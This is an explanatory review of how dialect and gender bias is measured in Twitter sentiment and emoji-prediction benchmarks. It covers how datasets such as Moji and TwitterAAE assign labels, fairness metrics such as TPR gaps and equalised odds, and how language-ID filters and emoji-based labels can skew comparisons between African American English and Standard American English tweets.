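# Demographic and dialect bias in Twitter sentiment and emoji-prediction benchmarks

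## Tweet benchmarks, their labels and how a gap between groups is measured

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the attitude they express, usually into positive, negative and neutral. Emoji prediction is a newer, related task in which a program receives the words of a message and must predict the emoji its author used. Researchers compare programs on both tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts with a reference label for each text. Many benchmarks use tweets because they are short, plentiful and often contain emoji.

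A benchmark score averages over all the tweets in a dataset, so a program can score well overall while making more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one group's tweets. Researchers have looked for such differences between speakers of African American English and Standard American English, and between men and women, although much of the work on author gender uses texts from platforms other than Twitter. A measured difference may come from the program, the labels, or the way researchers sorted authors into groups. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the datasets were built.

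### The two tasks

The usual form of tweet sentiment analysis comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same data. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017) describes an edition in which 48 teams took part. The most popular subtask that year was to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. "Apple releases a new update of its OS" is neutral because it reports an event without expressing a view of it. The organisers' instructions also contain a harder case, a football fan's remark that a Saturday without Leeds United does not feel normal. They marked it weakly negative overall and highly positive towards the club. The three-way task uses only the overall judgement, so a tweet like this counts as negative despite the fan's affection for the club.

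For emoji prediction, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval 2018 Task 2*, give the example of a tweet that begins "Sometimes I think I wanna change the world" and goes on to say that change starts with oneself. Its author added a red heart. The organisers deleted the heart, and a system had to pick it out of a list of 20 emoji. Nobody has to judge what the tweet means, because the right answer is whatever the author typed. The difficulty is that several other emoji would have suited the tweet just as well, and a system that picks a different heart is simply wrong. The best of 49 teams chose the author's emoji for 47% of the English test tweets. Its macro F1 was 36 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a system's guesses that are right with the share of true cases that it finds; "macro" means that rare emoji count as much as common ones.)

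### The datasets

Alec Go, Richa Bhayani and Lei Huang introduced Sentiment140, the oldest of the datasets below, in 2009. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, its noisy labels come from emoticons such as :) and :(. The distributed text no longer contains the emoticons, according to TensorFlow's catalogue entry.

Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) combined the SemEval sentiment and emoji data with five other tasks in *TweetEval*, adding no new labelled tweets to either dataset. They cut the emoji training data to a tenth to comply with Twitter's redistribution rules.

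Researchers use Moji mainly to test methods for reducing bias. It goes back to *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), which combined sentiment labels taken from emoji with dialect labels from an earlier corpus.

| Dataset | Year | Tweets | Classes | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | 2009 | 1,600,000 training, 498 test | Codes for negative, neutral, positive | Authors' emoticons (training set) |
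| SemEval-2017 Task 4, subtask A, English | 2017 | 50,333 training, 12,284 test | Positive, neutral, negative | Crowd annotators |
| SemEval-2018 Task 2, English | 2018 | 500,000 training, 50,000 trial, 50,000 test | 20 emoji | The emoji the author typed |
| Moji, original version | 2018 | 166,000 training, 10,000 development | Positive (happy), negative (sad) | Authors' emoji and emoticons, from fixed lists |
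| TweetEval, sentiment | 2020 | 45,389 training, 2,000 validation, 11,906 test | Positive, neutral, negative | Reused from SemEval-2017 |
| TweetEval, emoji | 2020 | 45,000 training, 5,000 validation, 50,000 test | 20 emoji | Reused from SemEval-2018 |

Later papers use a smaller version of Moji. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and each dialect. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) calls one version standard. Its training set is deliberately unbalanced, with 80% of the happy tweets in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Its test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of sentiment and dialect.

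Moji is also the only dataset in the table with a group label. The SemEval-2017 organisers encouraged teams to use demographic information and provided a script for downloading public profile details, including name, location and time zone. But a name and a time zone only allow a guess about the author. Researchers who want to compare how a system treats different groups on the other datasets have to add group labels afterwards.

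These collections stay in use for years. *SuperTweetEval* (Antypas, Ushio and colleagues, 2023), a successor to TweetEval, has 100 emoji instead of 20 and counts an answer as correct if the emoji chosen by the tweet's author is among the system's first five guesses, because some emoji are close matches for one another. For sentiment, it again uses the SemEval-2017 data, but from the subtask with a five-point scale and a named topic. The test tweets date from December 2016 and January 2017, so a labelling mistake from that winter could still affect scores on a benchmark released almost seven years later.

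### Distant supervision

Asking people to label tweets is slow and costs money. The alternative, distant supervision, labels data automatically from a clue already in it. For sentiment, a researcher decides that :) stands for positive and :( for negative, searches for tweets that contain one of them, gives each tweet the matching label, and deletes the emoticon so that a program has to work from the words. This method allowed Sentiment140 to have more than thirty times as many training tweets as SemEval-2017, whose organisers used at least five people for each tweet they annotated.

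Labeling tweets by a clue such as a typed smile assumes that the clue matches the correct label. Comparing groups requires the stronger assumption that it does so equally well for every group. If one group of authors often types a smile under bad news and another seldom does, the same rule produces worse labels for the first group, and nothing in the finished dataset shows this.

Moji uses distant supervision for its dialect labels as well as its sentiment labels, inferring dialect from the author's location and choice of words. Emoji prediction relies on distant supervision less, because the label is the emoji the author typed and so can hardly be wrong. But that emoji may not match the author's feeling, which matters when a program trained on emoji is used to analyse sentiment. DeepMoji is often used this way. It is a neural network trained on about 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of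 64 emoji each one contained. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) used it unchanged to turn every Moji tweet into a list of 2,304 numbers, then trained their classifiers on those numbers instead of the text.

### African American English and Standard American English

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many but not all African Americans speak, as do some other people. Some authors call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) traces the recognition of AAE as a system in its own right, rather than a defective form of another, to the linguist William Labov's 1972 work. It also stresses that AAE varies by region, generation and situation. Studies compare AAE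 with Standard American English (SAE), which some papers call General or Mainstream American English.

Three features of AAE grammar illustrate the difference. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, pair them with SAE equivalents:

- Habitual *be* marks something that happens regularly. "He be doing too much" corresponds to "He is always doing too much."
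- The null copula is the absence of a form of *to be*, as in "Your mama a weight-lifter."
- Negative concord spreads a single negation over several words. "I don't never have no problems" corresponds to "I don't ever have any problems."

AAE's grammatical rules have limits. For instance, speakers can leave out *is* and *are* but not *was* and *were*, according to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), a study of speech recognition.

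Such features could cause a sentiment classifier to make mistakes. The sentence about having no problems is good news, but it contains *don't*, *never*, *no* and *problems*, so a program that adds up the tone of single words will find more negative words in it than in its SAE counterpart.

These features are fairly infrequent, however. Dunlap and McCoy ran automatic detectors over 110,000 tweets from a corpus selected for probable AAE and found the null copula in about 255 of every 10,000 sentences and habitual *be* in about 44. De Timmerman and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech. A linguist searched 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers, each five turns long, for five grammatical features and found none of them in 37 excerpts. A tweet is much shorter than five turns of conversation, so many tweets by AAE speakers will contain no grammatical features of the dialect. Labeling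 the dialect of a single tweet therefore requires other evidence, such as vocabulary, spelling or where the author lives.

### Bias against authors and bias about people mentioned

Two different things go by the name of bias in sentiment analysis, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A program may change its output because of the people a text mentions. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of controlled test sentences, with the pair "I am a Black woman and I love this song" and "I am a White man and I love this song". A sentiment program should score both alike. Because the sentence names the group, an experimenter can swap that phrase and keep everything else fixed.

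A program may also do worse on texts by certain groups of people, whatever the texts are about. Most tweets do not state their author's dialect or gender, so information about the group reaches the program indirectly, through grammar, spelling, vocabulary, topics and emoji use. A program could pass every test that swaps identity words and still misread a large share of tweets in AAE. Moji, like most of the comparisons that matter for tweet benchmarks, tests for bias against authors.

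Dialect can also be swapped, with more effort. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes 20 pairs of short messages that express confrontation or frustration. The researchers wrote each message in SAE and made an AAE version by applying features from a list of nine, including habitual *be* and negative concord. They then had language models rate anger and toxicity without telling them the dialect. The two versions have the same content by design, so any difference in the ratings has to come from the wording. The method's weakness is that the AAE was generated by rules rather than written by speakers. De Timmerman and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which AAE features inserted by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning problems considerably less than human rewrites did. If the same holds for sentiment, such pairs will understate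 dialect bias.

Collected tweets avoid the artificial language but bring back the differences in content, because two groups of authors may write about different things and in different moods. If a program marks 60% of one group's tweets as happy and 40% of the other's, the gap may come from bias or from a real difference between the tweets. The usual measures therefore compare only tweets with the same true label.

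### Measuring a gap

For the class "happy", the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of happy tweets that the program classifies as happy, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other tweets that it classifies as happy. If the only other class is "sad", every misclassified sad tweet is a false positive for "happy", so the FPR for happy equals 100% minus the TPR for sad.

The TPR gap is the difference between two groups in the TPR for one class. In symbols, for a class y and groups z and z′:

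GAP(y) = TPR(y, z) − TPR(y, z′)

Ravfogel and colleagues keep the sign, which tells the reader which group does better. Han and colleagues take the absolute value. To get a single figure for C classes, they square the gap in each class, average the squares and take the root:

GAP = √[ (GAP(1)² + … + GAP(C)²) / C ]

This is the root mean square. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it gives large gaps extra weight. Gaps of 0 and 20 points in two classes average 10, but their root mean square is about 14.

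Suppose a model classifies 200 AAE tweets and 200 SAE tweets, with 100 happy and 100 sad tweets in each group. It gets 90 of the happy and 70 of the sad AAE tweets right, and 70 of the happy and 90 of the sad SAE tweets right.

| Measure | AAE | SAE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| TPR, happy | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| TPR, sad | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| FPR, happy | 30% | 10% | 20 |
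| Share classified as happy | 60% | 40% | 20 |

Accuracy is the same for both groups, but the model labels 30 of every 100 sad AAE tweets as happy, compared with 10 of every 100 sad SAE tweets. A service that used the model to find people in distress would miss those tweets. The signed gaps average zero, but their root mean square is 20 points.

The official benchmark scores would not show the difference either. SemEval-2017 and the sentiment part of TweetEval use average recall. Recall is the same as TPR, and its average over the two classes is 80% for both groups. Macro F1, the score for emoji prediction, is 79.8 for both. Showing the difference therefore requires reporting scores separately for each class as well as each group.

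Three criteria state what equal treatment would mean:

- Demographic parity requires that the model assign the positive class equally often in both groups. In the example it calls 60% of AAE tweets happy and 40% of SAE tweets.
- Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in both groups for the positive class. With happy as the positive class, the rates are 90% and 70%.
- Equalised odds requires the same TPR and also the same FPR. The false positive rates in the example are 30% and 10%.

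The model fails all three criteria, but a model can also meet one and fail another. Suppose that 60% of the AAE tweets and 40% of the SAE tweets in a test set were happy. A classifier that made no errors would then violate demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and they count it as an advantage of their criterion that a perfect classifier always meets it. In a two-class task, equalised odds means that the TPR gap is zero in both classes, so work on Moji can use the TPR gap as its main measure of fairness.

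Another approach is to examine the model's internal representation of a tweet. Elazar and Goldberg use the term leakage for cases where a second classifier, given only the numbers in that representation, can predict the author's group better than chance. Their supplement contains a proof that a model without leakage satisfies all three criteria in their balanced data. The conclusion holds for demographic parity, since nothing computed from numbers that carry no information about dialect can depend on dialect. The argument for equalised odds fails because it infers that each of two rates is the same for both groups from the fact that their sum is the same. For example, a model whose only internal number is its verdict could always be right about SAE tweets and guess at random on AAE tweets. In balanced data it would call half of each group happy, so the verdict would not reveal dialect, but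 the TPR gap would be 50 points. Removing leakage and closing error gaps are therefore separate goals. Han and colleagues saw something of this on Moji, where methods that hide the author's group without regard to the sentiment class achieved a worse balance of accuracy and fairness than other methods did.

The TPR gap also has a weakness, because it assumes the labels are correct. If 10 of every 100 AAE tweets labelled sad were in fact happy, and the SAE labels contained no errors, a program that classified every tweet correctly would show a TPR gap of 10 points for the sad class.

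A published gap between groups depends on a series of decisions, most of them made before anyone trains a model. The first is whom to include in the sample. The SemEval-2018 organisers took tweets from the United States with exactly one emoji from their list of 20, and Moji excludes anyone who never uses emoji or emoticons. Next, someone assigns the users to groups, as Elazar and Goldberg did when they kept only tweets whose predicted group had a probability above 80%. The sentiment labels then come from emoji or annotators. A model trained on this data learns whatever helps to predict the labels, including dialect if it correlates with sentiment in the training data. The last step is to compare the model's errors for each group.

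## How authors are assigned to a dialect or gender group

Many researchers, including Elazar and Goldberg when they built Moji, take dialect labels for tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built the corpus using where people tweeted from and the words in their tweets (*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016).

Simpler methods of assigning authors to a group have drawbacks. Searching for known African-American English (AAE) words finds only the kinds of AAE that someone has thought to search for. First names and surnames can hint at race, but many names on Twitter are obviously not real.

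### From a location to a dialect label

Blodgett and colleagues started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To concentrate on casual conversation, the researchers removed:

- tweets by authors with 1,000 or more followers
- tweets with three or more hashtags
- tweets containing "http", "follow" or "mention"
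- retweets

This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users, or about 0.4% of the archive.

For each tweet, Blodgett et al. (2016) looked up the percentages of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it was sent from. They then averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets. A user who sends half their tweets from an area that is 90% Black and half from one that is 30% Black gets a figure of 60%. Interpreting this as a 60% chance that the user is Black would require strong assumptions, and the researchers preferred to treat it as a rough proxy for the likely demographics of the user and their neighborhood.

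Location alone would give the same label to everything a person writes. The next step therefore brings in the words, through what statisticians call a mixed-membership model: each tweet can belong partly to several categories. There are four categories, one for each census group, and each has its own list of word frequencies. The program assigns every word in the corpus to a category and then revises these assignments one at a time, over 300 rounds. For a word w in a tweet m by user u, the probability of category k is

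P(k) ∝ [(N(w,k) + β/V) / (N(k) + β)] × [(N(m,k) + α·π(u,k)) / (N(m) + α)]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program calculates the right-hand side for all four categories and scales the results to add up to 1. The first bracket measures how typical the word is of the category. N(w,k) counts the occurrences of w currently in category k, and N(k) counts all the words in that category. V is the vocabulary size, and the constant β keeps the probability above zero for words that a category does not yet contain. The second bracket measures how well the category fits the rest of the tweet and the author's neighbourhood. N(m,k) counts the tweet's other words in category k, N(m) counts all its other words, and π(u,k) is the user's neighbourhood percentage for that group. A tweet's final score for a category is the share of its words in that category, averaged over the last 50 rounds.

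The constant α, which the researchers set to 10, gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten words. The tweets they sampled averaged 9.4 words, so in the second bracket the neighbourhood usually counts for more than the rest of the tweet.

Two invented five-word tweets show the consequence. The first comes from a user whose neighbourhood figure is 90% Black. All its words are equally common in every category, so its expected African American score is 90%. The second comes from a user whose figure is 20%. It contains four neutral words and *sholl* ("sure"), which is about 1,800 times as likely in the African American category as elsewhere. The model almost always assigns *sholl* to the African American category. Each neutral word then has a probability of (1 + 10 × 0.2) / (1 + 10), or about 27%, of being assigned there too, so the tweet scores about 42%. With a cut-off at 80%, only the first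 tweet counts as AAE, although it contains no dialect.

Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, acknowledge that a high score can come from either the neighbourhood or distinctive words. They hesitate to call the resulting collections "AAE" and "SAE", and use "AA-aligned" and "white-aligned" instead.

### How well the categories match the dialect

To check the model, Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as *iont* for "I don't" and *talmbout* for "talking about". Thirty were at least as likely in the African American category as in the others, and 13 were at least a hundred times as likely. The exception was *brotha*, which seems to have come into general use.

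They also searched for three grammatical constructions in tweets by users with high African American or high white scores. Habitual *be* was about 12 times as frequent in the AA-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, *gone* marking the future about 14 times, and *done* marking completed action about 9 times. This is good evidence that AAE is much more common in the AA-aligned collection, but it does not establish that any particular tweet is AAE, since even habitual *be* occurs in fewer than one in 200 sentences of tweets selected for probable AAE.

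The other categories are less reliable. An early version of the model had only two categories, African American and everything else, and it put Spanish words in the first. The four-category version moved them to the "Asian" category, along with other foreign languages. Users' scores for that category correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories. The "Asian" category is at least partly a catch-all, which makes it unsuitable as a group label.

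The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the neighbourhood figures are an input to the model. The researchers set α knowing that a higher value would raise the correlation.

### What an 80% cut-off keeps

Researchers usually turn scores into groups by keeping only the cases above 80%, but some apply this cut-off to users and others to single tweets. Blodgett and colleagues applied it to users and also required less than 5% Hispanic and Asian language combined, which gave them 830,000 AA-aligned and 7.3 million white-aligned tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also describes a rule for users, but allows up to 10% Hispanic and Asian language. Blodgett and O'Connor applied the cut-off to single tweets.

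Selecting users keeps all of their tweets, including ones that anyone might have written. If tweets are selected individually instead, someone who switches between dialects may appear in the data only when using one of them.

Either way, the cut-off removes authors in the middle of the scale. People who mix dialects, or who write AAE from a mostly white neighbourhood, tend to be excluded, so the comparison is between two extremes. This probably makes error gaps look larger than they would be between typical speakers. Elazar and Goldberg warned that their race labels were an extreme case because the labels depend so heavily on the language. A classifier given only the text predicted them correctly 84% of the time.

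However, a higher score does not always mean more dialect. Blodgett and colleagues divided the tweets into ten bands by African American score and counted the three grammatical constructions in each. All three became more frequent as the score rose, peaked at about 70% to 80%, and then declined. One possible reason is that the tweets get shorter, averaging 8.6 words in the second-highest band and 7.1 in the highest. A cut-off at 80% therefore excludes the band with the most AAE grammar.

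The score is much less reliable outside Twitter. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the classifier to C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, and asked three native speakers of AAE to judge a sample of the results. The speakers saw features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts with scores of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those with scores of 90% or more. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The result is little evidence of how accurate TwitterAAE itself is, because these pages are very unlike tweets and only 120 documents in the collection had scores in the top band. It does show that the score measures similarity in vocabulary, so a list of rappers' names can score highly without containing a sentence in AAE.

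### A comparison with what users say about themselves

In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) tested the TwitterAAE labels against a survey in which Twitter users stated their race or ethnicity and gave their account name. They analysed 3,937 of these users, including 374 who had chosen African American. They also trained models on the TwitterAAE labels and tried to use them to identify the users' racial or ethnic groups from their tweets.

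AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A model that classified whole users had an average AUC of 0.970 across the groups at reproducing the TwitterAAE labels, but only 0.729 at identifying the survey's African American users. On the same task, a model that scored individual tweets and averaged the results reached 0.802, and one trained on the survey answers reached 0.870 from text alone, with far less data. For Asian users, the two models based on TwitterAAE scored 0.560 and 0.614.

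The survey recorded users' race rather than their dialect, so it tests how well the labels match race, not how well they identify African American English. For example, if a Black user tweets in Standard American English, a Standard American English label counts as an error even though it correctly identifies the language.

Labels inferred from language may also be more accurate for some African American users than for others. In equal-sized samples, models trained on the survey data reached an AUC of 0.858 for women and 0.772 for men, 0.878 for users under 26 and 0.759 for older users, and 0.853 for users with incomes below $40,000 and 0.770 for those with higher incomes. If the accuracy of TwitterAAE's labels varies in a similar way, its AA-aligned group may overrepresent young women on low incomes, and differences between dialect groups would partly reflect age, gender and income.

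### How an "English only" filter changes the sample

Before analysing English tweets, researchers often run a language-identification tool and discard whatever it labels as another language. Blodgett and O'Connor mention that some of their own group had done this. One misclassified tweet they cite is "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", which the popular program langid.py classified as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

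In the 2016 study, langid.py rejected 13.2% of AA-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones. Twitter's own identifier rejected 8.4% and 5.9%, or 24.4% and 17.6% if a missing language code also counts as a rejection. Nearly all these rejections were mistakes. The researchers read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were unambiguously in another language.

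AA-aligned tweets tend to be shorter, and short tweets are harder to identify as English, so length could have explained the difference. The follow-up study therefore sorted 20,000 tweets into four length bands and compared tweets of similar length. The table shows the percentage that each tool correctly identified as English in the shortest and longest bands.

| Tool | AA-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AA-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
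|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

Tweet length does not explain the whole gap. The gap is largest for very short tweets in three of the four tools, and 41.7% of AA-aligned tweets in the corpus have five words or fewer. For long tweets, the gap is small, and it reverses with Twitter's identifier.

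If a researcher collects equal numbers of AA-aligned and white-aligned tweets of up to five words and keeps only those that Twitter identifies as English, the AA-aligned share falls from 50% to about 42%. In Blodgett and O'Connor's example, an analyst who counts opinions in these tweets would underestimate how often African American speakers' opinions occur by 27% relative to white speakers' opinions.

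The filter also changes which AAE tweets remain. In the 2016 study, all the language identifiers rejected more tweets as the African American score rose, so the tweets least like SAE were the most likely to be removed. An error gap measured on the remaining tweets will probably be too small. Balancing the sizes of the two groups afterward does not restore the missing kinds of tweet.

Blodgett and colleagues removed emoji before running langid.py because emoji gave strange results, so a language filter may behave differently on datasets of raw emoji tweets.

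When langid.py rejected a tweet, they still counted it as English if their model's African American, Hispanic and white scores for it added up to at least 90%. On new tweets from 2014, this raised the proportion correctly identified as English from 80.1% to 99.5% for tweets with high African American scores, and from 96.8% to 99.9% for tweets with high white scores. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters that developers use to clean web text for language models, and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than the English associated with white Americans.

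### Scoring dialect by its features

Another approach is to look for known features of AAE directly. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this for 2.7 million tweets sent from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. Their dialect density score combines fifteen features, including habitual *be*, *ain't*, missing forms of *to be*, and slang such as *finna*. They detected most of these by searching for particular words or sequences of parts of speech. For habitual *be*, for example, they searched for *be* between a pronoun and a verb. The score is the average of all fifteen features, each scaled from 0 to 1.

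A tweet counts as high-density if it scores 0.07 or more. One feature at full strength contributes 1/15, or about 0.067, so a tweet needs only slightly more than one such feature to qualify. This threshold is much lower than the term "high-density" suggests, but it is sensible for texts as short as tweets.

The score does not use location, so the researchers could use location to check it. They report that a tweet's score correlates at 0.68 with the African American share of its author's neighbourhood and at −0.66 with the white share. These correlations are more independent support than those for TwitterAAE, where the score is partly based on the author's neighbourhood.

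Anyone can see why a tweet received its score, and an author in a mostly white area can score as high as an author anywhere else. But the score reflects only features that linguists have described and programs can detect, and language tools are worse at analysing AAE. When Blodgett and colleagues tested a program that works out the grammatical relations between words, it found 80.4% of the relations they had marked in white-aligned tweets and 64.0% in AA-aligned ones.

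Two of the fifteen features are based on profanity, namely the n-word and *ass* in expressions such as "I divorced his ass". Tweets with high scores will therefore contain more swearing, which complicates the comparisons of detected anger that Dorn and colleagues made with the score. They also discarded tweets of five words or fewer, which make up over 40% of AA-aligned tweets in TwitterAAE.

### Gender labels

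Researchers seldom use grammar or location to assign author gender. Elazar and Goldberg used PAN16, a dataset of 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators looked up each user's LinkedIn profile, judged gender from the name and photograph, and left out unclear cases. The label is therefore an annotator's perception of the user's gender. The dataset also covers only people with LinkedIn profiles, who are unlikely to be typical of Twitter users.

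A large number of tweets can make a comparison look more precise than it is. Elazar and Goldberg took 170,000 tweets from PAN16, an average of about 390 per person if they used everyone in the dataset. Groups drawn from a few hundred people can differ by chance in job, age or favourite topics, and collecting more tweets from the same people does not remove those differences.

Other researchers use names alone, which works for far more accounts. *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling in the Me Too Twitter Hashtag Activism* (2020) describes a neural network trained on the characters of 58,046 usernames. The researchers tested it on people who had stated their gender in a survey:

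| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users with this label who were correctly labelled (precision) | 90.9% | 71.4% |
| Share of users of this gender whom the network found (recall) | 83.2% | 83.5% |

The network misclassified about one in six men and about one in six women. Its precision was much lower for men because of the survey sample, which must have contained about two women for every man. Women mislabelled as men therefore made up a large part of the smaller group labelled "men". In a sample with equal numbers, both precisions would be about 83%.

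Such mistakes make a real difference between men and women look smaller. Let a be a sentiment tool's error rate on women's tweets and b its error rate on men's. The group labelled "women" contains 9.1% men, and the group labelled "men" contains 28.6% women. The measured difference is

(0.909a + 0.091b) − (0.286a + 0.714b) = 0.623(a − b)

A true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 6 points. This estimate assumes that mislabelled users are typical of their gender, but a woman with a masculine username may write differently from other women.

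Asking users is the best way to learn how they identify, but it is expensive and reaches only those willing to answer. Profile descriptions cost less to use. In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2021) searched millions of profiles for words such as "black" and "latina" to identify users' race and ethnicity. Many matches did not refer to race, as with "black sheep". Several filters raised the share of correct matches in a test sample from 76.7% to 86.8%. The method relies on users who chose to mention their race publicly, and they may differ from those who did not.

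Researchers cannot use any of these gender labels to measure how a tool treats non-binary authors. PAN16 and the username network have only two categories. Elazar and Goldberg state in a footnote that gender is not binary, but defend using two categories by arguing that many real decisions still depend on them. Self-report alone does not solve the problem. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar gave their respondents an open field for gender, but compared accuracy only between women and men. They also excluded 153 multiracial users and 40 who had answered "other" from their analysis of race.

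### From texts to speakers

Each kind of label supports a different sentence about who is affected when a tool makes more errors on one group.

| Label | What an error gap would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterAAE score for a tweet | The tool does worse on tweets whose words or location point to Black neighbourhoods | Whether it does worse on Black authors overall |
| TwitterAAE score for a user | The tool does worse on people who mostly write such tweets | Whether this holds for AAE speakers who usually tweet in SAE |
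| Dialect density | The tool does worse on tweets with more of the listed features | Whether the authors speak AAE |
| PAN16 | The tool does worse on people whom annotators took to be women, or men | Whether this holds for people outside a small sample with LinkedIn profiles |
| Gender from usernames | The tool does worse on people with usernames typical of women, or men | How large the gap is between women and men |
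| Survey answers | The tool does worse on people who describe themselves in a certain way | Whether dialect is the cause |

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that dialect studies should not discuss texts separately from the people who speak the dialect. Speakers of African American English are mainly Black people in the United States who face systemic racism, and attitudes to the dialect help to justify that racism. On this view, describing a performance gap as a technical weakness on unusual text leaves out why the gap matters.

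The argument about harm is convincing. If a tool misreads tweets with strong AAE features, it misreads the people who write them, most of whom are probably Black. But a sample restricted to scores above 80% cannot show how often the tool misreads the average Black user, because that depends on how much of the person's writing has those features. In web text, even the link between AAE features and speakers is uncertain. Native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-written, and some came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect.

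The samples also leave out many speakers. TwitterAAE contains only people who shared their location, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar point out that these people are not representative of Twitter users, who are themselves not representative of the country. Some tweet mostly from places where they do not live, so they are matched to census figures for the wrong neighbourhood. The limit on followers removes popular accounts, and all the tweets date from 2013, so newer slang is missing.

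Datasets that researchers share as lists of account IDs lose users over time. In 2019, Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to download the accounts in three earlier datasets and found that 4.7%, 36.5% and 60.0% of the users were no longer available. Two teams that use the same dataset a few years apart may therefore be testing their tools on different people.

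## Emoji as stand-ins for sentiment labels

Moji takes its sentiment labels from emoji by distant supervision. These labels may be more reliable for one dialect than the other, depending on which emoji the researchers chose and how speakers of each dialect use them.

### How Elazar and Goldberg made the labels

Elazar and Goldberg labelled the TwitterAAE tweets in four steps:

1. They drew up a list of positive emoji and a list of negative emoji. To these they added emoticons such as :) :-) :D and =) on the positive side and :( :-( and =( on the negative side.
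2. They kept tweets that contained something from one list and discarded any tweet with items from both.
3. They gave each remaining tweet the sentiment of its list.
4. They deleted the emoji from the text.

They also removed duplicates and tweets of fewer than three tokens (words or punctuation marks). Later studies, such as *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022), keep these labels, which take the sentiment from the deleted emoji.

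The rule has no neutral class. One tweet in the dataset reads "Getting ready for school", and its label depends entirely on which emoji its author added.

Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data, so it does not show how often the rule labels tweets in each dialect as positive. In a larger version that LabHC shares on Hugging Face, 62% of 117,036 AAE tweets have a positive label, compared with 69% of 2.1 million SAE tweets. The two groups may have written in different moods or about different things, or they may use the listed emoji differently, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

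### What the words alone reveal

Elazar and Goldberg trained a classifier directly on the balanced data, and it predicted the right sentiment label for 67.4% of tweets, compared with 50% for guessing. The same type of network predicted whether a tweet had mentioned another user with 81.2% accuracy, so a weak network does not fully explain the lower accuracy on sentiment.

The researchers read the classifier's errors and found many of the tweets were ambiguous. One was "I can't take Amanda seriously". The classifier called it negative, but the person who wrote it had added an emoji from the positive list. Without the emoji, the sentence could be a complaint about Amanda or affectionate teasing.

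Elazar and Goldberg do not say how many errors were ambiguous or whether ambiguity was more common in one dialect, and they looked only at tweets that the classifier got wrong. Their finding also covers two different problems, both of which lower a classifier's score. One is missing information. The label of the Amanda tweet may well be correct, since "positive" is right if the author was amused, but with the emoji deleted, nobody can tell. The other is label noise, a mismatch between the label and what the author meant, and only this problem makes the score itself wrong.

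Emoji seem to help readers judge a tweet's sentiment. For *Sentiment of Emojis*, Kralj Novak, Smailović and colleagues (2015) had 83 people label 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. When two people labelled the same tweet, they agreed on 64.1% of tweets with emoji and 58.3% without. The two sets contained different tweets, though, and people may add emoji to messages whose sentiment is already easier to judge.

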